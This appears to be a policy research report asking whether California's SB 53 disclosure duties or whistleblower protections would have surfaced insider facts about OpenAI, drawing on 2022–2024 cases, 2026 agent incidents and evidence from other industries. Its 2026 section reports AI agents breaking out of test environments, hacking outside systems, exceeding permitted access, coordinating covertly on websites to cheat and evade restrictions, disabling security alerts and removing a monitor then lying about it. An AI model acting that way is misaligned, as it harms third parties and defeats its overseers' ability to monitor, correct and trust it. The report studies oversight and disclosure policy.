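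If SB 53 had been in force in 2022, it probably would not have covered OpenAI. The company's revenue was far below $500 million, and outside estimates put the computing power used to train GPT-4 below the law's threshold. A fair test of the disclosure duties therefore has to assume that the law already treated OpenAI as a large frontier developer, and that OpenAI's frontier AI framework repeated the safety promises the company had made elsewhere.

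### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In a June 2024 New York Times article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

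This account was second-hand, and Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, initially said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. Microsoft later conceded the point, as Warren and Trahan noted. Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI also describes an unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, and Business Today (2025), citing the book, reported that the company's independent directors learned of it informally. The missing approval is therefore well established, but the claim that the joint board let the rollout go ahead anyway still depends on Kokotajlo's account.

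Outsiders saw part of this at the time. Fortune (2023) reported in February that users in India seemed to have encountered the strange chatbot months before an American columnist made it famous. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may be true of 2020, but it gave readers no reason to suspect that the tests had later used GPT-4.

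The British government also received an incomplete account. Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Microsoft (2023) told it about the joint board and said the company had used the process on several frontier models, including GPT-4. This could be accurate too, because Shaw said a predecessor of the board had approved the first GPT-4 release in early 2023. British officials learned that the safeguard existed, but not that Microsoft had once bypassed it.

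SB 53 would probably have produced another document of this kind. The law requires a large developer to publish its review process and follow it, but not to report its failures to follow it. If OpenAI had complied, it would have insisted on the review before Microsoft began testing, and there would have been no lapse to reveal. If it hadn't, only people at the two companies could have known, because a user in India could see that the chatbot was behaving strangely but not that an approval was missing.

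The law also might not have covered Microsoft, which ran the test. As late as January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. OpenAI might not have owed a transparency report for the test either, because the statute doesn't count giving a model to someone else mainly to develop or evaluate it as deployment.

The lapse has only a weak connection to catastrophic risk. The chatbot told a columnist that it loved him, but nobody has suggested that it could have helped kill 50 people. The lapse matters mainly because the two companies planned to rely on the same board to stop a more dangerous model.

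### The 2023 breach of OpenAI's messages

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed it. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or other law enforcement, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

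This account comes from two unnamed people who spoke to The New York Times in July 2024. The Star ran the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI's reply was about Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had written his security memo to the directors after the breach. The article contains no denial of the breach, so the basic facts are fairly firm. The executives didn't call the FBI because of who they believed the hacker was, and outsiders can't check that belief.

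Officials clearly did not know this. It is less clear how much it bore on catastrophic risk, since the hacker took design details and not a working model. The Star also reports that studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found that AI was not significantly more dangerous than search engines. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said the theft of her company's latest technology probably wouldn't be hugely harmful to society. Aschenbrenner and some of his colleagues worried about what a foreign government could take through the same weak defences once the models were more powerful.

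OpenAI could have complied with SB 53 and still kept the breach secret. Unauthorised access counts as a critical safety incident only if it involves a model's weights and results in death or bodily injury. A company must describe in its framework how it protects its unreleased models, but it does not have to list the break-ins it has suffered.

OpenAI executives announced the breach to staff. It still took about 15 months to become public, so a fact can stay inside a company for a long time even when many employees know it.

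### One week to test GPT-4o

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. The following spring, some members of its safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risk so that the company could launch GPT-4o in May. Three unnamed people described this to The Washington Post, whose July 2024 article was republished by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

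OpenAI confirmed the schedule but not the failure. A member of its preparedness team, which ran the tests, said they took place in a single week, which he described as "squeezed" but enough time. He said the team had held practice runs for several weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities. He added that he and the company's leaders had agreed in April that if the tests showed anything alarming, they would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. Fortune (2024) later gave the testing period as nine days, a small difference.

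This is the best established of the four cases, because OpenAI accepts the central fact. It is also the most directly connected to catastrophic risk, because the tests involved were meant to detect that risk. But the employees who complained had expected the model to pass, and no one has shown that it was dangerous.

The White House knew that OpenAI had promised to test its models, and a White House spokeswoman said President Biden expected companies to keep their commitments. Nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone had told officials how little time the testers had.

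Under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It could have truthfully reported that it had tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks and that the model stayed below its danger thresholds. The law doesn't require a company to say how long the tests took or whether the testers thought they had enough time. If OpenAI had set a minimum testing period in its framework, a one-week test might have broken the law. But a company writes its own framework and has little reason to include a rule that could delay a launch. If OpenAI had included such a rule and ignored it, the safety team would have known, and the hired evaluators might have noticed the rush.

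### What Helen Toner said the directors didn't know

Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman in November 2023, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions", as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. She was already a critic of the industry, and had just argued in The Economist with another former director, Tasha McCauley, that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself, according to Fortune (2024).

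Bret Taylor, the new chair, replied that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return and that the company remained focused on its mission. A law firm's review for the new board had concluded that the old directors did not fire Altman over concerns about product safety. Both points concern the decision to fire him and do not contradict Toner's claim that the information was wrong.

More specific evidence has appeared since. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. In May 2026 Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model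 to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra.

All three women had worked with Altman and come to distrust him, and Musk runs a competing company. Still, the women held different positions and describe the same kind of problem, and two of them spoke under oath. Toner's general claim is probably true, although outsiders can't verify each conversation.

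Officials lacked these facts, and for a time the people with a legal duty to oversee the company lacked them too. The Startup Fund is unrelated to catastrophic risk, and the safety approvals are only indirectly related because the enhancements themselves may have been harmless.

SB 53 does not require executives to tell directors about safety approvals, though it requires them to pass on employees' reports from the internal channel. It also bans materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The ban is not expressly limited to published statements, so a prosecutor might argue that it covers what a chief executive tells the board. OpenAI could reply that a company talking to its own directors is not making a statement to anyone. Either way, the Attorney General would first have to hear about the conversation, and few people besides the directors and senior executives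 could report it.

If executives misinform the directors about an approval, the same error can also end up in the company's public reports, and the directors won't know to correct it.

### The four questions, case by case

| Case | Did officials lack the fact? | Did it bear on catastrophic risk? | Would a company that complied with SB 53 have disclosed it? | If the company had not complied, who could have known? |
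|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | Probably, until June 2024 | Weakly, as a failure of a safeguard | No, but compliance should have prevented the lapse | Staff at OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Breach of internal messages | Yes, until July 2024 | Indirectly, as a sign of weak security | No | OpenAI had no duty to report it; only its staff and the hacker knew |
| GPT-4o testing | Probably, until July 2024 | Directly, though nobody has shown the model was dangerous | The results, but not the hurry | The safety team, and perhaps hired evaluators |
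| Inaccurate information to directors | Yes, and for a time so did the directors | Partly, where it concerned safety approvals | Probably not | Senior executives, and directors who later found out |

The answers to the last two questions support whistleblower protections more strongly than the answers about catastrophic risk do. Disclosure duties would not have informed officials in any of the four cases. Officials who learned these facts would have had better reason to doubt the company's security and its safety promises, but they would not have discovered an imminent disaster.

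### Why the gap would have survived

The breach of OpenAI's messages falls outside SB 53's disclosure duties, and more serious facts could too. LawAI notes that the law doesn't require a company to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, although it protects a covered employee who reports one. Suppose that a month after a company releases a model, its testers discover that the model gives expert help with making a pathogen. The company has already published its transparency report. Its periodic summaries to the state cover only its own use of its models. Nobody has been hurt, so it doesn't have to file an incident report. The company might not have to tell the state anything until it released a new version.

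Lawmakers could cover this case by requiring companies to report such discoveries, so on its own it supports wider disclosure duties as much as whistleblower protections. But lawmakers can't list in advance every fact that will matter about a new technology. A general duty to report "anything important" would leave the company to decide what was important, and OpenAI's executives sincerely thought the 2023 breach didn't need to be reported to the FBI.

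Wider disclosure duties also don't help when a company breaks them and outsiders can't tell. Outsiders can notice a missing document. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 before publishing the tool's safety report. But they usually can't tell that a company shortened or skipped a test unless someone who was there says so. Two months after that launch, according to the same brief, OpenAI substantially reduced the time and resources it spent on safety testing, and the public learned of this only because the Financial Times reported it.

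The law's penalty of up to $1 million per violation is no deterrent if the Attorney General never hears of the violation. OpenAI writes both its framework and its transparency report, so a state lawyer comparing them would have only the company's own account. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told The Washington Post in 2024, "We have no meaningful assurances that internal policies are being faithfully followed." SB 53 makes it illegal to ignore those policies, so employees can report violations, but the law gives the state no routine way to find them.

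The GPT-4o case also involved a disagreement that no document would have recorded. Everyone agreed that the tests took about a week, but the preparedness team's representative thought that was enough, while one of his colleagues thought the process had failed. A published summary gives the company's conclusion, and SB 53 doesn't require a company to add that some of its experts disagreed. The same applies to the disagreement over the 2023 breach, which executives considered minor and Aschenbrenner considered a warning.

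A disclosure duty seems unlikely to close this part of the gap. Lawmakers could require companies to publish dissenting opinions, but managers would then have a reason to discourage staff from writing them down. Employees who disagree with their managers may also be wrong. GPT-4o caused no known catastrophe, as its testers expected, but that doesn't show that a week of testing would be enough for a more capable model.

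### The facts came out anyway

The press made all four cases public without the help of SB 53, and while OpenAI's confidentiality agreements were in force, so a sceptic could reasonably ask why employees need the law.

The public usually learned of these events late. It found out about the Indian test at least 17 months after the test began, and about the breach about 15 months after OpenAI's staff did. Altman's reported statement about the three GPT-4 enhancements became public more than two years after he made it. The hurried tests became public after only two months, but that was after the launch, too late for an official to ask OpenAI to wait.

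The people who spoke also took risks that most employees might not accept. Kokotajlo had been prepared to give up equity he valued at about $1.7 million. The sources for the GPT-4o story asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. Anonymity protected them but made their accounts harder to check, and the first reports about India show the risk of relying on second-hand information. Microsoft could deny Kokotajlo's story outright, and Platformer, writing that month, had no evidence beyond his word and the company's. An official with the power to demand records might have settled the matter sooner.

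The objection is still partly right. SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers, but these facts came out through journalists, a podcast and a lawsuit. Nobody knows whether the same people would have called the Attorney General instead. LawAI also notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour. If an employee had reported the 2023 breach to the state, officials would have known more but might have been unable to act.

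### Could audits, testing or lawsuits do the same job?

Independent audits are the most serious alternative. An auditor with full access to OpenAI's records in 2023 could have asked for the joint board's approval of every GPT-4 test and found that one was missing. The security logs would have shown the breach, and comparing the joint board's approvals with what Altman told the directors might have exposed the discrepancy Toner later found. A year later, an auditor could have read the GPT-4o testing schedule. In principle, audits could have uncovered something in all four cases without anyone risking a job.

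California has no such audits, because the legislature dropped the yearly ones once planned for SB 53. A yearly audit would probably have reached GPT-4o only after the launch. It would also have depended on good records, and a company that skips a review may leave no record that it did so. An auditor would have to interview testers to find out that they thought a week was too short, and the testers would need some assurance that they wouldn't lose their jobs for answering honestly.

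Auditors have insiders too. In April 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 53 described a separate bill, AB 1405, which would have created a public register of AI auditors and set minimum standards for their transparency, confidentiality and ethical conduct. The bill also included whistleblower protections for some of the auditors' employees, so its author evidently didn't think audits made such protections unnecessary.

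Government testing lets outside experts find worrying behaviour in a model without help from a whistleblower. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an Anthropic model it was testing had engaged in social engineering, which means manipulating people to get around security. But the four OpenAI cases were about a missing approval, a break-in, a tight schedule and a chief executive's candour, and testers who had only the model could not have discovered any of them. Government tests would have helped most with GPT-4o, where a second set of results would have made the hurry at OpenAI less important.

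Lawsuits can reveal how a company behaved, because courts can force it to hand over documents and make its executives testify under oath. Musk's case against OpenAI did this on a large scale. Heath (2026) read thousands of pages of unsealed evidence for *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, and GeekWire went through more than 200 documents on OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. The case also produced the sworn testimony of Murati and McCauley, which is the best support for Toner's account.

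That evidence arrived too late to guide decisions about the models it concerned. Musk first sued in February 2024, and Murati's testimony about the safety board became public in May 2026. By then, OpenAI had replaced its 2023 models several times. The case also required a plaintiff who could afford a long lawsuit, and it survived only because OpenAI's repeated attempts to have it dismissed failed. Musk lost at trial and plans to appeal, KTVU reported. His lawyers were trying to prove that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so they had no reason to search its files for every danger to the public.

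Nobody can bring a similar suit under SB 53's disclosure rules, which only the Attorney General can enforce. He could seek documents if he suspected a violation, but in cases like these the reason for suspicion would most likely come from an employee.

Each alternative would therefore close part of the gap. Audits would close the most, if auditors could see the records promptly and talk to staff in confidence. Such audits would considerably weaken the case for whistleblower protections but not remove it, because auditors also need people to tell them where to look.

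### The cases that never surfaced

The four cases are a poor guide to how often insiders know something important that officials don't. They all come from one company that journalists watched closely, during a period when several of its staff and directors had fallen out with its chief executive. A company with contented employees or better-kept secrets might have had worse lapses that nobody has heard about, or none at all.

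The number of hidden cases depends on what share of such facts eventually comes out, which nobody knows. If half come out, the four known cases suggest that about four more remain secret. If only one in ten comes out, they suggest about 36 more. Researchers can't tell which estimate is closer, so the known cases show that this kind of gap can exist, but not that it is common.

These four facts are even weaker evidence of how serious the hidden ones are. Insiders might take more risks to reveal a grave danger than a rushed schedule. If so, the worst facts should be the most likely to emerge, and the mildness of these four is reassuring. But a company would also guard a grave danger most carefully, and the detailed evidence for it might be too hazardous to give to a reporter. Musk's lawsuit offers a limited check, since thousands of pages of OpenAI's internal records and testimony became public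 and the reporting on them describes no concealed threat of mass harm. That is modest evidence that OpenAI was not hiding one in 2023, but it reveals little about the more powerful models that came later or about companies that nobody has sued.

The cases also date from before any law required these companies to disclose this information. If breaking a promise had carried a penalty, OpenAI might have been more careful about the joint board's approvals or allowed more time for GPT-4o. Its conduct then is therefore an imperfect guide to how large the gap would be at a company now subject to SB 53.

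## How have disclosure duties worked since January 2026?

In SB 53's first eleven months, a watchdog group used documents OpenAI had published to accuse the company of breaking the law twice. The law played no visible part in revealing the year's more alarming events, in which OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' systems or hid what they were doing. The public learned of these from a victim, independent researchers, the Australian prime minister and eventually OpenAI. The company now publishes cases that no US law requires it to disclose.

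### What is public so far

A search found no list of the companies that have published frontier AI frameworks since January, or of what they redacted from them. It isn't clear how many companies must publish one, since LawAI could name only two frontier developers in January. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework and also publishes safety reports on its models. Nearly all the evidence about the law's first year concerns OpenAI, which journalists and watchdogs follow closely.

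The incident reports that companies send to OES are even harder to assess because they are confidential. The first OES summary is not due until January 2027, and the public doesn't know how many reports, if any, OES has received. Some of OpenAI's agents misbehaved while doing internal work, and the company may have mentioned this in its internal-use summaries to OES, so California officials may know more than the public does.

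### Two complaints built on OpenAI's own documents

In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman said it was the company's first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help someone cause serious harm by hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It argued that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, and so had broken SB 53 by not following its own framework.

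*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex, and had concluded from its tests and internal experts' judgment that the model lacked that ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

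The Midas Project made this complaint within about a week of the release and did not need an insider to do so, which is a success for the disclosure duties. A year earlier, the same discovery would have shown only that OpenAI had broken a promise.

But the dispute soon reached a question that outsiders could not answer. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. An honest safety report could leave out whether the advisory group's members agreed about the new model, and whether OpenAI had always read its framework this way or had settled on this reading once the model crossed the threshold. Someone who attended the group's meetings would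 know the first and might know the second.

The second complaint was simpler because it concerned missing documents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for "loss of control", and that the Midas Project said OpenAI had not done so for its new Astra models. This is the easiest kind of breach for an outsider to notice, and the complaint does not depend on anyone's opinion of what the models can do.

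The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A search found no public action on either complaint by early December. The state could be investigating privately, but if it isn't, companies will learn that a documented accusation leads to little more than a week of bad press.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI after a series of incidents involving its AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the attack on Hugging Face, as CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported. Because that allegation concerns how OpenAI controlled its models rather than what it disclosed,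 the case may do little to test the disclosure duties unless the state also argues that OpenAI broke its own framework. Bonta didn't need SB 53 to find out about the attack, because Hugging Face had announced it months earlier.

### How the agent incidents came out

Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, told a conference in August that staff had not realised their models had broken out of the test environment until Hugging Face disclosed the hack in July, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. It was the second such breakout.

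A quieter incident began in May, when OpenAI's agents took over a little-used German wiki for programmers. They made more than 15,000 edits, leaving each other advice on how to cheat at tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. Independent researchers found the messages in late August. Seetharaman and Satter reported the incident on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, citing two people who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI then confirmed the incident. The company said it had not disclosed it because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

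Within days, outside investigators had found more websites that the agents had used. *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman) covers findings from six individuals or groups, all of whom found more than ten additional websites. One counted 18 and another 23. The agents' behaviour on these sites was closer to spam than to hacking. The man who hosts the German wiki said OpenAI had not contacted him, even though the wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

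In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. The company told the Australian government in September, by emailing an inbox for security reports from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*.

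By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases on a page it set up after the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) found that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later. The four newest cases all happened in June. In one, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use.

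The two cases of weakened monitoring became public faster. OpenAI reported on 20 October that one agent had switched off automatic alerts to its security team, and that another had removed a monitor from a program and then told the user it hadn't. Both agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

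| Incident | When OpenAI knew | When officials learned | When and how the public learned | Critical safety incident under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | When Hugging Face disclosed it | No earlier date is public | July, from Hugging Face | Probably not |
| Messages on the German wiki, from May | Some weeks before 4 September | The European Commission had a report by 7 September | 4 September, from researchers and the press | Arguable |
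| Medicare portal, 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September, by email | About 24 September, from the Australian prime minister | Probably not |
| Four June cases published together | August or September for three of them | No date is public | Mid-October, from OpenAI | Probably not |
| Weakened monitoring, October | By 6 October for the removed monitor; no date is public for the alerts, switched off on 3 October | No date is public | 20 October, from OpenAI | Arguable |

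### Did any of them meet the legal definition?

OpenAI labelled two of the four June cases "critical" on its own scale, which is unrelated to SB 53's term. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and nobody has reported a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage from any of these events. That leaves the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test for such deception.

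SB 53 doesn't seem to cover the Medicare breach, because the agent got past an Australian server's defences and nobody has reported that it deceived OpenAI. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack either, and that Scott Wiener called this a mistake.

The cases of the wiki and the removed monitor come closer. The agents on the wiki tried to hide their behaviour from human monitors while working on research questions, not during a test of whether they would deceive anyone. The other agent removed the monitor during an ordinary coding job and then lied about it. A lawyer could argue that the lie didn't help remove the monitor because it came afterwards. The stronger argument is that the lie might have kept the monitor from being restored.

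The definition also requires that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", so both cases would then depend on that test. OpenAI could say that cheating on research questions is far less serious than killing 50 people. It suggested that the monitoring cases might be "benign" over-persistence, though it admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that the company did not consider them its most severe. Many security experts think basic precautions would have prevented many of this year's incidents, which also makes them look less like signs of a coming catastrophe. But Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge researcher who read some of the wiki messages, thought they should increase concern about large groups of agents colluding. Agents that coordinate and hide from their developer are an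 early form of the loss of control that SB 53 lists among its catastrophic risks.

Reasonable people could disagree about whether the removed monitor was a critical safety incident, and OpenAI decides first. If it classified the incident that way, it had 15 days from the discovery on 6 October, until 21 October, to tell OES. OpenAI published its account on 20 October, but outsiders can't tell whether it also filed a report with the state.

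Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". OpenAI itself said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The request may be partly self-interested, since a stronger law would also bind OpenAI's competitors. But the present threshold is hard to defend when both the bill's author and OpenAI, whose conduct it did not cover, want to change the law.

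### How much of the delay was an information gap?

For much of the time before these incidents became public, OpenAI didn't know about them either. An information gap exists only once somebody inside the company knows about an incident. Australia could not have learned of the breach in July through a disclosure duty or a whistleblower, because OpenAI had not yet noticed it.

The Medicare case has the best-documented dates, because the Australian parliament received almost 100 pages of emails and messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to build a timeline. The agent got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs, and the company emailed the Australian government on 10 September. OpenAI was apparently unaware of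 the breach for up to 54 days, then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling the government.

The second period is the information gap. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. That reason is believable and does not suggest a cover-up. The government then took another nine days to pass the news from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office.

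SB 53 would have shortened the gap only a little, even if the breach had counted as a critical safety incident. OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Australia. The report would also have gone confidentially to a Californian agency rather than to the government whose system the agent had entered.

The wiki case is worse for OpenAI because, according to people familiar with the matter, its officials knew for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face attack. After that attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar incidents. Ryan said the company refused to answer, so the lawmakers lacked the information even though they had asked for it.

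The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but it would not say when. It is therefore unclear whether the Act's broader reporting duty informed officials before the press broke the story, which SB 53 apparently had not done.

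OpenAI seems to be noticing problems sooner. It says it has improved its security controls and now monitors all of its evaluation runs and all reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It published the October monitoring cases within about two and a half weeks, while the June cases took about four months. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because an October incident that takes four months to find could not yet be on the list. OpenAI also found in its own evaluations that the written reasoning of its Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour, which could make later incidents harder to detect.

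### What voluntary disclosure adds

OpenAI's publication of the 19 cases is the best evidence against a large information gap, because a company determined to keep officials ignorant would not have published them. Many of the cases embarrass the company, and outsiders would probably never have found some of them, such as those in which agents hid their mistakes during training.

OpenAI also promised to keep disclosing incidents. On 16 September it announced a procedure under which it publishes straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that more complex cases take longer, especially those involving other organisations. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers unexpected or concerning behaviour, a far lower threshold for reporting than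 SB 53's.

The exception for complex cases matters because they are the ones where somebody else has been hacked and most needs to know. OpenAI adopted the procedure less than two weeks after the press exposed the wiki, and can abandon it at any time. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no shared disclosure standards.

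Outside review had similar limits. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, to investigate. OpenAI set the terms, under which they reviewed roughly a week of events and had a few days at its offices. The review did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after that week. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access and have to consider how hard they can press it.

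Companies other than OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. Anthropic said its models had hacked outside companies in three cases, and Meta acknowledged that one of its models had reached the internet during testing. Both blamed a configuration error by a testing contractor, Irregular, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. OpenAI has more known cases, but that may partly reflect how hard it and others have looked for them.

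The 2026 record suggests a moderate gap in disclosure. Officials lacked important facts for weeks after OpenAI's staff knew them, and SB 53's threshold was too high to require disclosure of most of those facts. But the company eventually published a good deal of information, and none of the known incidents caused mass harm.

### Did employees' reports play a part?

A search found no case in which an employee's report to the Attorney General or another authority revealed one of these incidents. Such reports can be confidential, so their absence from the news is weak evidence that none were made. Hugging Face discovered the attack on itself, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records.

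Insiders did contribute to the wiki story, though they spoke to journalists. The researchers could see the agents' messages and, from the site's logs, visits that seemed to come from OpenAI staff, but only people close to the company could say that its officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. Four of them also told Seetharaman and Satter that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. Nolan wrote that employees had described pressure from executives to keep quiet. That claim goes further than the original article and needs more support.

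Under OpenAI's new disclosure procedure, any employee may flag a suspected case, and one who thinks the company should publish it but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. Those leaders would also bear much of the embarrassment if the case became public.

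## What does whistleblowing in other industries show?

Employees expose a large share of corporate wrongdoing even in industries where companies must disclose a great deal and regulators can inspect them. This is a good reason to expect SB 53's required disclosures to leave out things employees know. The evidence that legal protection makes more employees speak up is weaker, and the effect seems to depend on how much a company stands to lose by retaliating.

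### Who exposes corporate fraud

Large US companies with publicly traded shares must publish audited accounts, and the SEC can investigate them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied alleged frauds at such companies. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, then removed foreign firms, smaller firms and suits that looked frivolous, which left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. They read hundreds of news articles on each one to find out who first exposed it.

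Managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. The employees' share is probably an underestimate, because a journalist with a secret source inside the company would usually get the credit. The study credits the discovery of Enron's fraud to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the Enron whistleblower.

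Auditors' share of the discoveries rose from 6% to 24% after Congress and the accounting profession gave them more responsibility in 2002. This supports the case for auditing AI companies.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases. Tips uncovered 43% of them, compared with 15% for internal audits, the next most common source, and no more than 3% for external audits. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they exposed about 24% of all the frauds, plus some of those reported anonymously. However, the members chose which cases to submit, and these are frauds against the employer. A company that wants to know when a manager is stealing from it may not want to hear that its main product is dangerous.

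### Boeing's 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, and the manufacturer must give the agency detailed information about its design. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX, but two of the planes later crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

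Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but later extended it to low speeds, including those just after take-off. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. The group then left MCAS out of its training report, and many pilots did not know the software existed. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury later acquitted Mark Forkner, one of the two pilots, of fraud, so how much he knew and intended is still disputed.

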